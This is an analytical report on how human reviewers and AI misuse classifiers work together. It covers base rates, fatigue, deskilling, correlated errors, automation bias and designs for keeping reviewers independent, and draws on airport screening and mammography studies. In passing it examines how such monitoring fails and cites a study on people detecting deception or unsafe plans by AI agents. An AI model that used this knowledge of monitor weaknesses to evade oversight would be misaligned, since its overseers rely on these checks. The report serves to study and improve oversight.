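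The reviewer needs a cutoff above which to call a case a violation. At any x, the violation curve is e^(2x − 2) times as high as the harmless curve. A reviewer who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad will make the fewest errors with this cutoff:

cutoff = 1 + ½ ln(harmless cases ÷ violations)

If half the cases in the queue are violations, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the cutoff is 1. About 16 percent of the violation curve lies below 1, so the reviewer misses that share of violations. The chatbot company's queue has 910 harmless cases and 90 violations, a ratio of about 10. The cutoff rises to 2.16, which is above the center of the violation curve, and the reviewer misses 56 percent of violations.

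| Share of the queue that is real | Cutoff | Violations missed | Harmless cases upheld as violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.95 | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 9% | 2.16 | 56% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90% | Under 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and diligent in every row. With the 9 percent queue, a cutoff of 2.16 produces about 51 misses and 14 false alarms, or 65 errors. Keeping the cutoff at 1 would produce 14 misses but 144 false alarms, or 158 errors. The higher cutoff is therefore better by the reviewer's own standard, even though the reviewer then misses more than half of the violations.

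The standard may be wrong for the job. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the reviewer should divide the ratio in the formula by ten. For the 9 percent queue, this gives almost exactly 1, so the cutoff returns to about 1 and the miss rate to about 16 percent, with about 130 more false alarms a day. A company can therefore influence how many violations its reviewers miss by changing what it rewards and punishes, even if it doesn't change the queue.

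The top row of the table shows the reverse problem, which can arise when a classifier is very precise. A reviewer who finds a violation in almost every case needs little evidence to confirm the next one. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes research in which people searching simulated baggage made more false alarms when 98 percent of the bags contained targets. Reviewers would give innocent users less protection in such a queue, although it would contain fewer innocent users.

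These figures show which way rarity pushes an observer who knows how rare violations are, but they don't predict moderators' error rates. Nobody has shown that misuse cases form two neat curves, and Buser notes that curves of equal width fit X-ray inspection poorly. Real reviewers also know only roughly how common violations are, and they may weigh the two errors differently from case to case.

Reviewers may not shift in that direction if they never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people received feedback after every answer than when they received none. They also describe experiments on classification, which is closer to moderation than searching for a tool is. In those experiments, the effect reversed without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include more borderline cases in it. A moderator who sees few real threats might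 likewise start to treat angry jokes as threats.

Most feedback in misuse review is probably one-sided, because appeals reveal almost only false alarms. Reviewers who hear mainly about false alarms have a reason to demand more evidence before confirming a flag. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment that found the opposite effect, in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer.

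### Time, fatigue and distress

Lowering the threshold also increases the work. At two minutes per case, the chatbot company's original 1,000 flags take about 33 hours to review, or a little over four eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 flags take about 21 shifts. If the company doesn't add staff, reviewers have 24 seconds per case, which is enough to read a summary or a highlighted passage but far too little for a 300-message conversation.

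The numbers at real companies are much larger. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the appeals would fill about 46 eight-hour shifts a day. Spending two minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans in the same period would fill about 260 more. This workload gives companies a strong incentive to automate most decisions and reserve human review for a small share of cases.

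The best evidence on speed and fatigue again comes from airports. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed 41 screeners at an international airport for four months to see whether longer sessions would be safe. The screeners inspected more than 430,000 images. Twenty-two worked for up to an hour at a time, and the others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The researchers measured how many of the projected fictional threats the screeners caught.

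Screeners who worked longer sessions caught a smaller share of threats over time only when they were handling many images per minute. They sped up as the session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier airport study in which detection stayed steady among slower screeners but fell among those handling more than 5.4 images a minute. The faster group caught 94 percent of fictional threats at first, 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

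These results suggest that a long shift may do less damage without a quota than with one. But airport images take seconds to check and rarely upset anyone, while misuse reviewers may spend hours reading about suicide, child abuse or torture. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. The moderators were suing Meta and a contractor, so they weren't a random sample, and the diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among moderators generally.

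Distress is harmful whether or not it affects accuracy. It could also lead reviewers to skim the most disturbing passages, or to leave once they have become good at the job. A company might not notice this distress from its accuracy figures. In Buser's laboratory experiment, screeners who worked for an hour without breaks reported more distress than those who took breaks, but performed just as well.

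Some platforms are replacing moderators. In August 2025, TikTok told hundreds of trust and safety staff in Britain that their jobs were at risk as it reorganized the work around AI, other European offices and outside contractors. It said automation already found and removed more than 85 percent of the content it took down for breaking its rules. Moderators in Berlin, where a team of about 150 faced similar plans, had gone on strike the month before.

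Not every job cut is evidence that AI can do the work. Telus, a contractor, laid off about 2,000 people in Barcelona in 2025 after losing moderation work for Meta, which said it was moving the work elsewhere. The 85 percent figure is a share of what TikTok removed, so it leaves out violations that both the software and the moderators missed.

Better software can give reviewers more time for each image. OpenAI's newer image classifier, which cut the number of images needing review by 48 percent, would let the same number of reviewers spend almost twice as long on each remaining image. If the company also cut the number of reviewers by 48 percent, each image would get the same time as before, and fewer reviewers would be available during a surge.

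### Losing practice

Reviewers who rely on a classifier every day may also become worse at working without it. Automation bias affects a decision while the machine's output is on the screen, so hiding the output can prevent it. Lost skill would remain even with the output hidden, and it would matter most when the classifier broke down or users found a way around it.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious areas on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using such software in late 2021. They compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months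 before the software was introduced and in the three months after.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. The difference was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers suggested that the doctors had become less attentive and less motivated when working without the software.

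But this was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The doctors were also much busier. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, so tiredness or haste could account for some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had built up over more than 2,000 examinations.

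The cause is harder to identify because, in the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the patients they examined with AI, which was also below the 28.4 percent they had found before they had any help. Lost skill could have lowered both later rates, but so could heavier workloads or a group of patients with fewer adenomas. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use the software for several months, then test all the doctors without it on comparable patients.

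Even a modest loss of skill would weaken human review as a backup. A reviewer who has spent a year checking highlighted passages has had little practice reading whole conversations for unmarked signs of misuse. The company might still be relying on an error rate it measured before that year began.

### When the threshold changes

A developer can change a classifier's threshold in minutes, and the next morning the same reviewers may face a queue five times as long with a much smaller share of real violations. The earlier example assumed that they would still confirm 90 percent of the flagged violations, so the number caught under serial review rose from 81 to 86. If they confirmed less than about 84 percent (81 ÷ 96), the developer would catch fewer violations than before, even though its classifier was flagging more.

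The loss would be far greater for the observer in the worked example, who would confirm about 39 of the 90 violations in the old queue but only 16 of the 96 in the new one.

The developer can't correct for this with a formula, because the threshold also changes which cases reviewers see. The six extra violations had lower scores and may be harder for people to recognize. Many of the extra false alarms may be easier to dismiss, since the classifier gave them lower scores too. The change in workload also has an effect, which depends on whether the company hires more reviewers.

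A reviewer error rate measured under one threshold therefore doesn't apply under another, and a rate from a training test doesn't apply to daily work. If half the cases in the test are violations, as half the mammograms in the laboratory showed cancer, reviewers may miss 12 percent of the violations in the test and 30 percent of the same cases in their daily work.

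## The chance that classifier and reviewer fail together

Suppose a company finds that its classifier misses 5.9 percent of a set of violations and that its reviewers, who read every case without seeing the classifier's output, miss 5.8 percent of the same set. If either one can trigger action, a violation goes undetected only when both miss it. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.34 percent, or about three in every 1,000 violations.

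The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that reviewers miss 5.8 percent of the violations the classifier missed, the same as their overall rate. At Salem, the equivalent assumption was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred because the two trains shared a cause of failure. A classifier and a reviewer can fail together without sharing parts or influencing each other if some cases are hard for both.

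### Easy and hard cases

Suppose that 90 percent of the violations are easy and 10 percent are hard, with these miss rates:

| Kind of violation | Share of violations | Classifier misses | Reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 40% |

The averages are the ones the company measured:

classifier = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.059

reviewer = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058

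naive product = 0.059 × 0.058 ≈ 0.0034

If all the cases of one kind are equally hard, and reviewers work without the classifier's output, it is correct to multiply within each kind. The company should therefore multiply first and average afterwards:

both miss = 0.9 × (0.01 × 0.02) + 0.1 × (0.50 × 0.40) = 0.00018 + 0.02 ≈ 0.020

The classifier and reviewers both miss 2.0 percent of violations, almost six times the rate found by multiplying their average miss rates. Hard cases make up a tenth of all violations, about 85 percent of those the classifier misses, and 99 percent of those both miss. The reviewers' conditional miss rate, the share of the classifier's misses that they also miss, is 0.020 ÷ 0.059, or 34 percent. Reviewers therefore reduce the number of missed violations by a factor of about three, while a manager who relied on their average miss rate would expect a factor of 17.

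### The covariance of difficulty

This result comes from research on software diversity. In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why versions of a program written by separate teams generally wouldn't fail independently, although engineers had hoped they would.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, this gives:

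P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. So even programmers who never communicate will write programs that tend to fail together. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), concluded that the assumption of independent failures had proved untenable.

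Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions produced by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A classifier and a reviewer are a pair of this kind. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the cases that are unusually hard for one are also unusually hard for the other:

P(both miss) = classifier's average × reviewer's average + covariance

To calculate the covariance, take each kind of case, multiply the classifier's distance from its average by the reviewer's distance from theirs, and weight the result by how common that kind is:

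easy: 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.059) × (0.02 − 0.058) ≈ 0.0017

hard: 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.059) × (0.40 − 0.058) ≈ 0.0151

The covariance is the sum, 0.0168. Adding the naive product of 0.0034 gives 0.020, as before.

The estimate depends on how finely the company divides its cases. Suppose the hard cases consist of two equal groups. In one, the classifier misses 90 percent and reviewers miss 70 percent; in the other, each misses 10 percent. The average miss rates for hard cases are still 50 and 40 percent, but the chance that both miss a hard case is 32 percent instead of 20, and the chance across all cases rises from 2.0 to 3.2 percent. A company that divided its cases only into easy and hard would underestimate its risk even if its arithmetic were correct.

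The theory is also limited in what it can predict for one company. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, pointed out that both models describe the average behavior of a randomly chosen pair of versions. A company has a particular classifier and group of reviewers, whose failures may overlap more or less than those of a typical pair.

### When the reviewer sees the classifier's output

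The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer works alone. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents a model for people who can see the machine's output, with computer-aided mammography as the case study.

They first considered a model based on the intended procedure, in which a reader examines the X-ray alone and then checks the software's marks. That would make the reader and the software parallel detectors, with a joint failure rate given by the covariance formula. But nothing forced readers to work in that order. Noticing a feature and judging it also aren't separate steps that an observer can time or score. The researchers therefore preferred a model that makes no assumption about how the machine influences the person:

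P(person misses) = P(machine succeeds) × P(person misses, given that it succeeded) + P(machine fails) × P(person misses, given that it failed)

The calculation treats each class of cases separately, then weights the classes by how common they are. In mammography the reader makes the final decision, so the system fails whenever the reader does. In misuse review, if a flag is enough to trigger action, only the second half of the formula contributes to the chance of missing misuse.

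Priming changes the last probability in the formula. Suppose the company now shows its reviewers the classifier's output on every case, and they are reassured when it hasn't flagged one. Where the classifier failed, they miss 5 percent of easy violations instead of 2, and 60 percent of hard ones instead of 40:

both miss = 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.00045 + 0.03 ≈ 0.030

Serial review, even without priming, loses the 5.9 percent of violations that the classifier misses, plus the flagged violations that reviewers dismiss:

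dismissed = 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.018 + 0.020 = 0.038

total missed = 0.059 + 0.038 = 0.097

| Arrangement or assumption | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| Either can act, failures assumed independent | 0.34% |
| Either can act, shared difficulty included | 2.0% |
| Either can act, shared difficulty and priming | 3.0% |
| Classifier acts alone | 5.9% |
| Serial review, action waits for the reviewer | 9.7% |

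In this example, serial review misses more violations than the classifier or the reviewers would alone. These figures leave out the protection serial review gives innocent users.

The chance that both fail depends on the mix of cases as much as on the miss rates. If users learn which violations are hard to detect and the hard share doubles to 20 percent, the figure for shared difficulty without priming also doubles, to 4.0 percent, even though neither the classifier nor the reviewers have become worse at any kind of case. Strigini and colleagues describe the same problem in applying trial results to ordinary use, since a trial may contain unusually many difficult cases.

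Their model also helps show which improvements are worth making. In their invented example, the software misses 7 percent of easy cancers and 41 percent of difficult ones, and 90 percent of cancers in ordinary use are easy. Readers miss 18.9 percent of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by a factor of ten lowers that figure only to 18.7 percent, because readers do almost as well on those cancers when the software misses them. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 percent.

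Strigini and colleagues call the difference between the person's two miss rates an "importance index", because it appears to show how much the machine's success or failure affects the person. They warn that the index can mislead. In the company's example without priming, reviewers miss 34 percent of the violations that the classifier missed and 4 percent of those it caught. These reviewers never saw the classifier's output, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from mixing easy cases with hard ones.

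### What the medical data show

The 50-reader mammography trial lets us compare the naive product of the two failure rates with the true joint rate. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that readers without prompts missed 14.0 percent of the cancers that the software had marked correctly and 57.1 percent of those it hadn't. The software failed on about 25 percent of the cancers and the unaided readers on 24.7 percent, which gives a naive product of 6.2 percent, but both failed on 14.3 percent of the cancers.

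That 14.3 percent is also the best result the pair could have achieved in the trial, a cut of 10.5 percentage points in the readers' miss rate, if readers had accepted every correct prompt and kept all their own correct decisions. In practice, the prompts made no significant difference to the readers' average miss rate.

The readers' and the software's errors were much less correlated for false alarms than for misses. Unaided readers wrongly recalled 18.9 percent of the healthy patients whose images the software had marked and 15.5 percent of those it had left unmarked. A pair's false alarms can therefore be close to independent even when its misses are far from independent.

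The trial included too few unmarked cancers to establish how readers respond when the software marks nothing. It also could not provide reliable rates for ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 percent of patients have cancer, and where readers in Britain have earlier images and often decide together. Alberdi and colleagues suggested tuning the software to detect more of the cancers that people tend to miss, even if its average accuracy didn't improve.

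More recent data suggest the same. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages in the table are calculated from those counts.

| Task | AI wrong | Clinician wrong at first | Product of the two | Both wrong at first | Both wrong after clinician saw AI's answer |
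|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 19.8% | 23.7% | 4.7% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Heart ECG | 30.0% | 40.7% | 12.2% | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| Spinal X-ray | 22.2% | 21.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Bleeding risk, bowel video | 16.5% | 27.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.3% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 17.4% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Colorectal lesions | 27.1% | 23.1% | 6.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% |

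Before the clinicians saw the AI's answer, they and the AI were both wrong on the same case 1.0 to 2.4 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Seeing the answer made the clinicians more accurate overall in all seven studies. But in six of them it also increased the share of cases that both got wrong, because some clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. A company that measured only its reviewers' average accuracy would miss this increase in shared errors.

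These figures combine misses with false alarms. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, so the researchers' choice of errors may have affected the overlap. The two that used real systems had ratios of 1.0 (spinal X-rays) and 2.1 (colorectal lesions).

### When people are strong where the classifier is weak

The covariance can also be negative, which makes joint failures rarer than the naive product. Suppose half of all violations are brief requests buried in very long conversations, of which the classifier misses 2 percent and tired reviewers miss 20 percent. The other half are veiled threats, of which the classifier misses 20 percent and reviewers miss 2 percent. Each channel misses 11 percent on average, so the naive product is 1.2 percent. But if the misses are independent within each kind of violation, both channels miss 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4 percent, of each kind.

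For this to happen, reviewers must do better on the cases that are hard for the classifier than they do on other cases. Doing better than the classifier on those cases isn't enough. In the easy-and-hard example, reviewers missed 40 percent of hard violations and the classifier missed 50 percent, but the covariance was still strongly positive.

Coded messages are likely to be harder than plain ones for both the classifier and the reviewer, so they are not a promising source of negative covariance. A reviewer who knows the slang of a fraud forum may understand a message that the classifier scores as harmless, but would probably find a plainly worded request easier still. It would be evidence of negative covariance if reviewers who hadn't seen the classifier's output missed a smaller share of coded violations than of plain ones.

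Context across sessions looks more promising in theory. If a user spreads a request over five conversations, a classifier that scores each one separately has little to detect, while a reviewer with the whole account history may easily see the pattern. The company would have to show that reviewers find it in the time they normally have. The advantage would shrink if an automated monitor also read the whole history, or if reviewers saw only one conversation.

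Reviewers may have a temporary advantage on new tactics, since a classifier trained on last year's violations may miss a method invented last week. To test this, a company could collect violations from the first weeks of a new tactic, before retraining the classifier, and compare reviewers' miss rate on them with their usual miss rate. Reviewers may do no better than the classifier if their instructions also describe only last year's methods. Any advantage may also disappear after retraining, so an old measurement wouldn't justify relying on that advantage later.

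All of these tests require many violations from a source that depends on neither the classifier nor the reviewers, such as outside tips. At the rates in the easy-and-hard example, the classifier would miss about 59 of 1,000 known violations, and reviewers would miss about 20 of those 59. The estimated conditional miss rate would be 34 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 22 to 46 percent.

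### Combinations compared with the better of the two

A larger body of research examines whether people and AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

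| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

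AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

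Campagner and colleagues formalize that explanation. If the final answer always matches the person and the AI when they agree, the combination can be more accurate than either alone only if the person is usually right when overruling the AI and the AI is usually right when the person gives way. In four of their seven studies, the AI alone was more accurate than the combination, and clinicians who overruled it were usually mistaken. The combination beat both in the other three.

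These findings apply most directly to systems in which a person makes the final decision, as in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis. They apply less to a company that lets automatic blocks stand and uses reviewers only to find further violations. That arrangement can't catch fewer violations than the classifier alone, although it may raise more false alarms. The experiments also mostly measured overall performance, which can fall even when a person catches some of what the machine misses.

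Later work has complicated the result but not overturned it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have meant the losses were disappearing as AI systems and experiments improved.

An update by the original team suggests otherwise, at least for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 experiments, which produced 171 of the results, also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

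The update excluded simple classifiers, so it applies better to misuse classifiers built on language models than to older kinds. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different developer checked others. They caution that models from different families may make similar errors, so shared difficulty is a problem for their quality control too.

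The newer analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better, relative to the better of the two alone, when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of that kind and couldn't establish a benefit. The newer finding is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in ways that the analysis didn't account for.

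## Ways to keep reviewers independent, and how to test them

Some cases will always be hard for both a classifier and its reviewers. The rest of the overlap between their errors depends on when reviewers see the classifier's verdict, who selects their evidence and how cases reach them. A company can change all three, though each change takes time, costs money or reduces privacy.

### Judging before seeing the score

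In blind reading, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the classifier's. The software shows the conversation without a score, category or highlighted passage. It also presents cases in random order, because a ranked list would reveal the score. Once the reviewer chooses a verdict, the software locks it and shows the score. The reviewer can then add a second verdict.

Hiding the classifier's scores and labels until the reviewer reaches a verdict keeps them from priming the reviewer, but a reviewer who sees only flagged cases still knows that the classifier flagged each one. Revealing the score afterwards can help the reviewer catch something they overlooked, but it may also persuade them to give up a correct verdict. To avoid missing violations this way, a company can ask for a second look when a reviewer dismisses a high-scoring case, but let a finding of "violation" stand, whatever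 the score, until another person has read the case. This rule catches more misuse, but some innocent users will be wrongly treated as violators.

Designers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think about a decision before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

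In one forcing design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and a sixth condition had no AI.

| Correct ingredient chosen | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
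|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who used the forcing designs were right more than three times as often as those who saw its suggestion at once, but much less often than people who had no AI. Overall, the forcing designs and the immediate suggestions led to similar performance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

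The 27 percent also counts final answers, which participants gave after they could see the AI's suggestion. If a company wants its reviewers to act as a second channel, it should measure their locked first verdicts, which the score can't have influenced.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a company that lets reviewers choose the screen they find most comfortable may end up with the one that keeps them least independent. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

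A company could also require reviewers to give reasons before their verdict. For example, they might have to select the message that best supports a violation and write one sentence on how the case could be harmless. Both verdicts should take the same amount of work, since Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer of a machine's suggestions when they had to type a correction. If this takes 30 seconds per flag, it adds about eight hours of work a day, or one more shift, for the chatbot company's queue of 1,000 flags.

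### Evidence without a verdict

A machine can also help reviewers by finding evidence without telling them what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with raters who checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted what it found, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and a tenth worked without it. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the AI gave the correct verdict on 60.5 percent of them.

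Raters without help correctly judged 71.3 percent of the sentences that the AI got right and 61.5 percent of those it got wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3 and 64.0 percent. Only the first gain was statistically significant, so the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts correctly judged 86 percent of the sentences the AI got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it got wrong.

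The benefit disappeared with practice. By a later round, the unaided accuracy of raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer made them more accurate on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Professional misuse reviewers have far more practice than these raters, so machine-selected evidence may help them little, and seeing the machine's verdicts may reduce their accuracy more.

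Reviewers aren't independent of the machine if they see its possible answers, even when its confidence is hidden. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human judgments on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks, such as recognizing deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. In one arrangement, the AI model Sonnet showed raters up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. The researchers took the most common answer from three raters.

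On items that Sonnet got wrong in a separate test, groups of three raters were right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent with the candidate answers. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5 versus 61.7 percent) because the groups with candidate answers did better on the items Sonnet got right. Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7 to 81.2 percent. The researchers caution that the comparison was observational, so the candidate answers may not have caused all of the difference.

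In the fact-checking experiment, the useful quotations came from websites. Misuse reviewers would likewise need material that the classifier didn't write, such as the full conversation, the account's earlier bans or a web search on a place the user mentions. In the violent fiction example, a search could have shown that the school was real. The software should open the whole conversation by default, even though it takes longer to read, so that reviewers don't see only the evidence selected by the classifier.

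### A second reader who doesn't know the first verdict

A second reader can correct the first reader's mistakes only if the two judge the case independently, so the software has to hide the first verdict. It also has to send second readers a mix of upheld and dismissed cases, because anyone who received only dismissals would know what the first reader had decided.

In the earlier example with easy and hard violations, one reviewer missed 34 percent of the violations that the classifier missed. Suppose that a second reviewer has the same miss rates, and that the two err independently within each kind of violation. About 15 percent of the classifier's misses are easy and 85 percent are hard, so:

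both reviewers miss = 0.15 × 0.02² + 0.85 × 0.40² ≈ 0.14

The second reader cuts the conditional miss rate from 34 to 14 percent. If the second reader knew the first verdict and always agreed with it, the rate would stay at 34 percent. The rate would fall less if both readers followed the same flawed instructions, which is a reason to use an outside company for the second reading.

A second AI model would be cheaper than a second person, but its errors may overlap more with the first model's. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between errors, where 0 means no association and 1 means that two sources always fail together. The correlation was 0.60 between two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model. People's errors were therefore more independent, but they still overlapped considerably with the models'.

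Reading every case twice would raise the chatbot company's reviewing time from 33 to 67 hours a day. The company could limit second readings to its most dangerous categories and a random tenth of the rest.

### Cases from outside the classifier's queue

None of these measures helps with a violation that never reaches a reviewer. To rely less on the classifier to select cases, a company can add cases from user reports, outside tips, random samples and detection tools built by others, and hide each case's source from reviewers. Some of the added cases will be violations that the classifier missed. Reviewers also can't assume that the classifier flagged every case they see, so a case's presence in the queue is weaker evidence of a violation.

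The mixture has to include enough other cases to make reviewers doubt whether any given case was flagged. If the company adds 100 random unflagged conversations to its 1,000 flags, reviewers can still assume that a case was flagged and be right 91 percent of the time. If it adds 1,000, they would be right only half the time, but the share of real violations would fall from 9 to about 4.5 percent, and reviewers tend to miss more when violations are rare. Reports and tips avoid this problem if enough of them are real. Adding 200 reports to the flags instead, 30 of them about real violations, would raise the share to 10 percent. Reviewing random conversations also reduces innocent users' privacy to some extent.

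Separate investigators, who start from outside leads, can be even more independent if they write down the lead and their first conclusion before anyone looks up the classifier's score. They then don't depend on the queue, the score or the classifier's choice of evidence. If they can also report harm that the usage policy doesn't cover, they may reveal a gap that the classifier and the reviewers share.

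Investigators are expensive and can examine only a few cases, but any violation they find can become a test for reviewers if the classifier scored it as harmless.

### What breast screening shows

Breast screening is the best-tested combination of machine triage and human reading, and it provides the strongest evidence that machine selection and prompts need not spoil human judgment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists.

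In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

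| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports the trial's detection rates and a 44 percent cut in reading workload with AI support. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is below the 20 percent increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading wasn't unacceptably worse. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the trial didn't establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers.

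Sensitivity can rise overall even if radiologists get worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses. The German PRAIM study contains some data on this. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use software with two AI features:

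- Normal tag: the worklist marked mammograms that the AI considered very unlikely to show cancer.
- Safety net: the radiologist first read the mammogram without further AI help. If they called it unsuspicious and the AI considered it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and the suspicious area, and asked them to reconsider.

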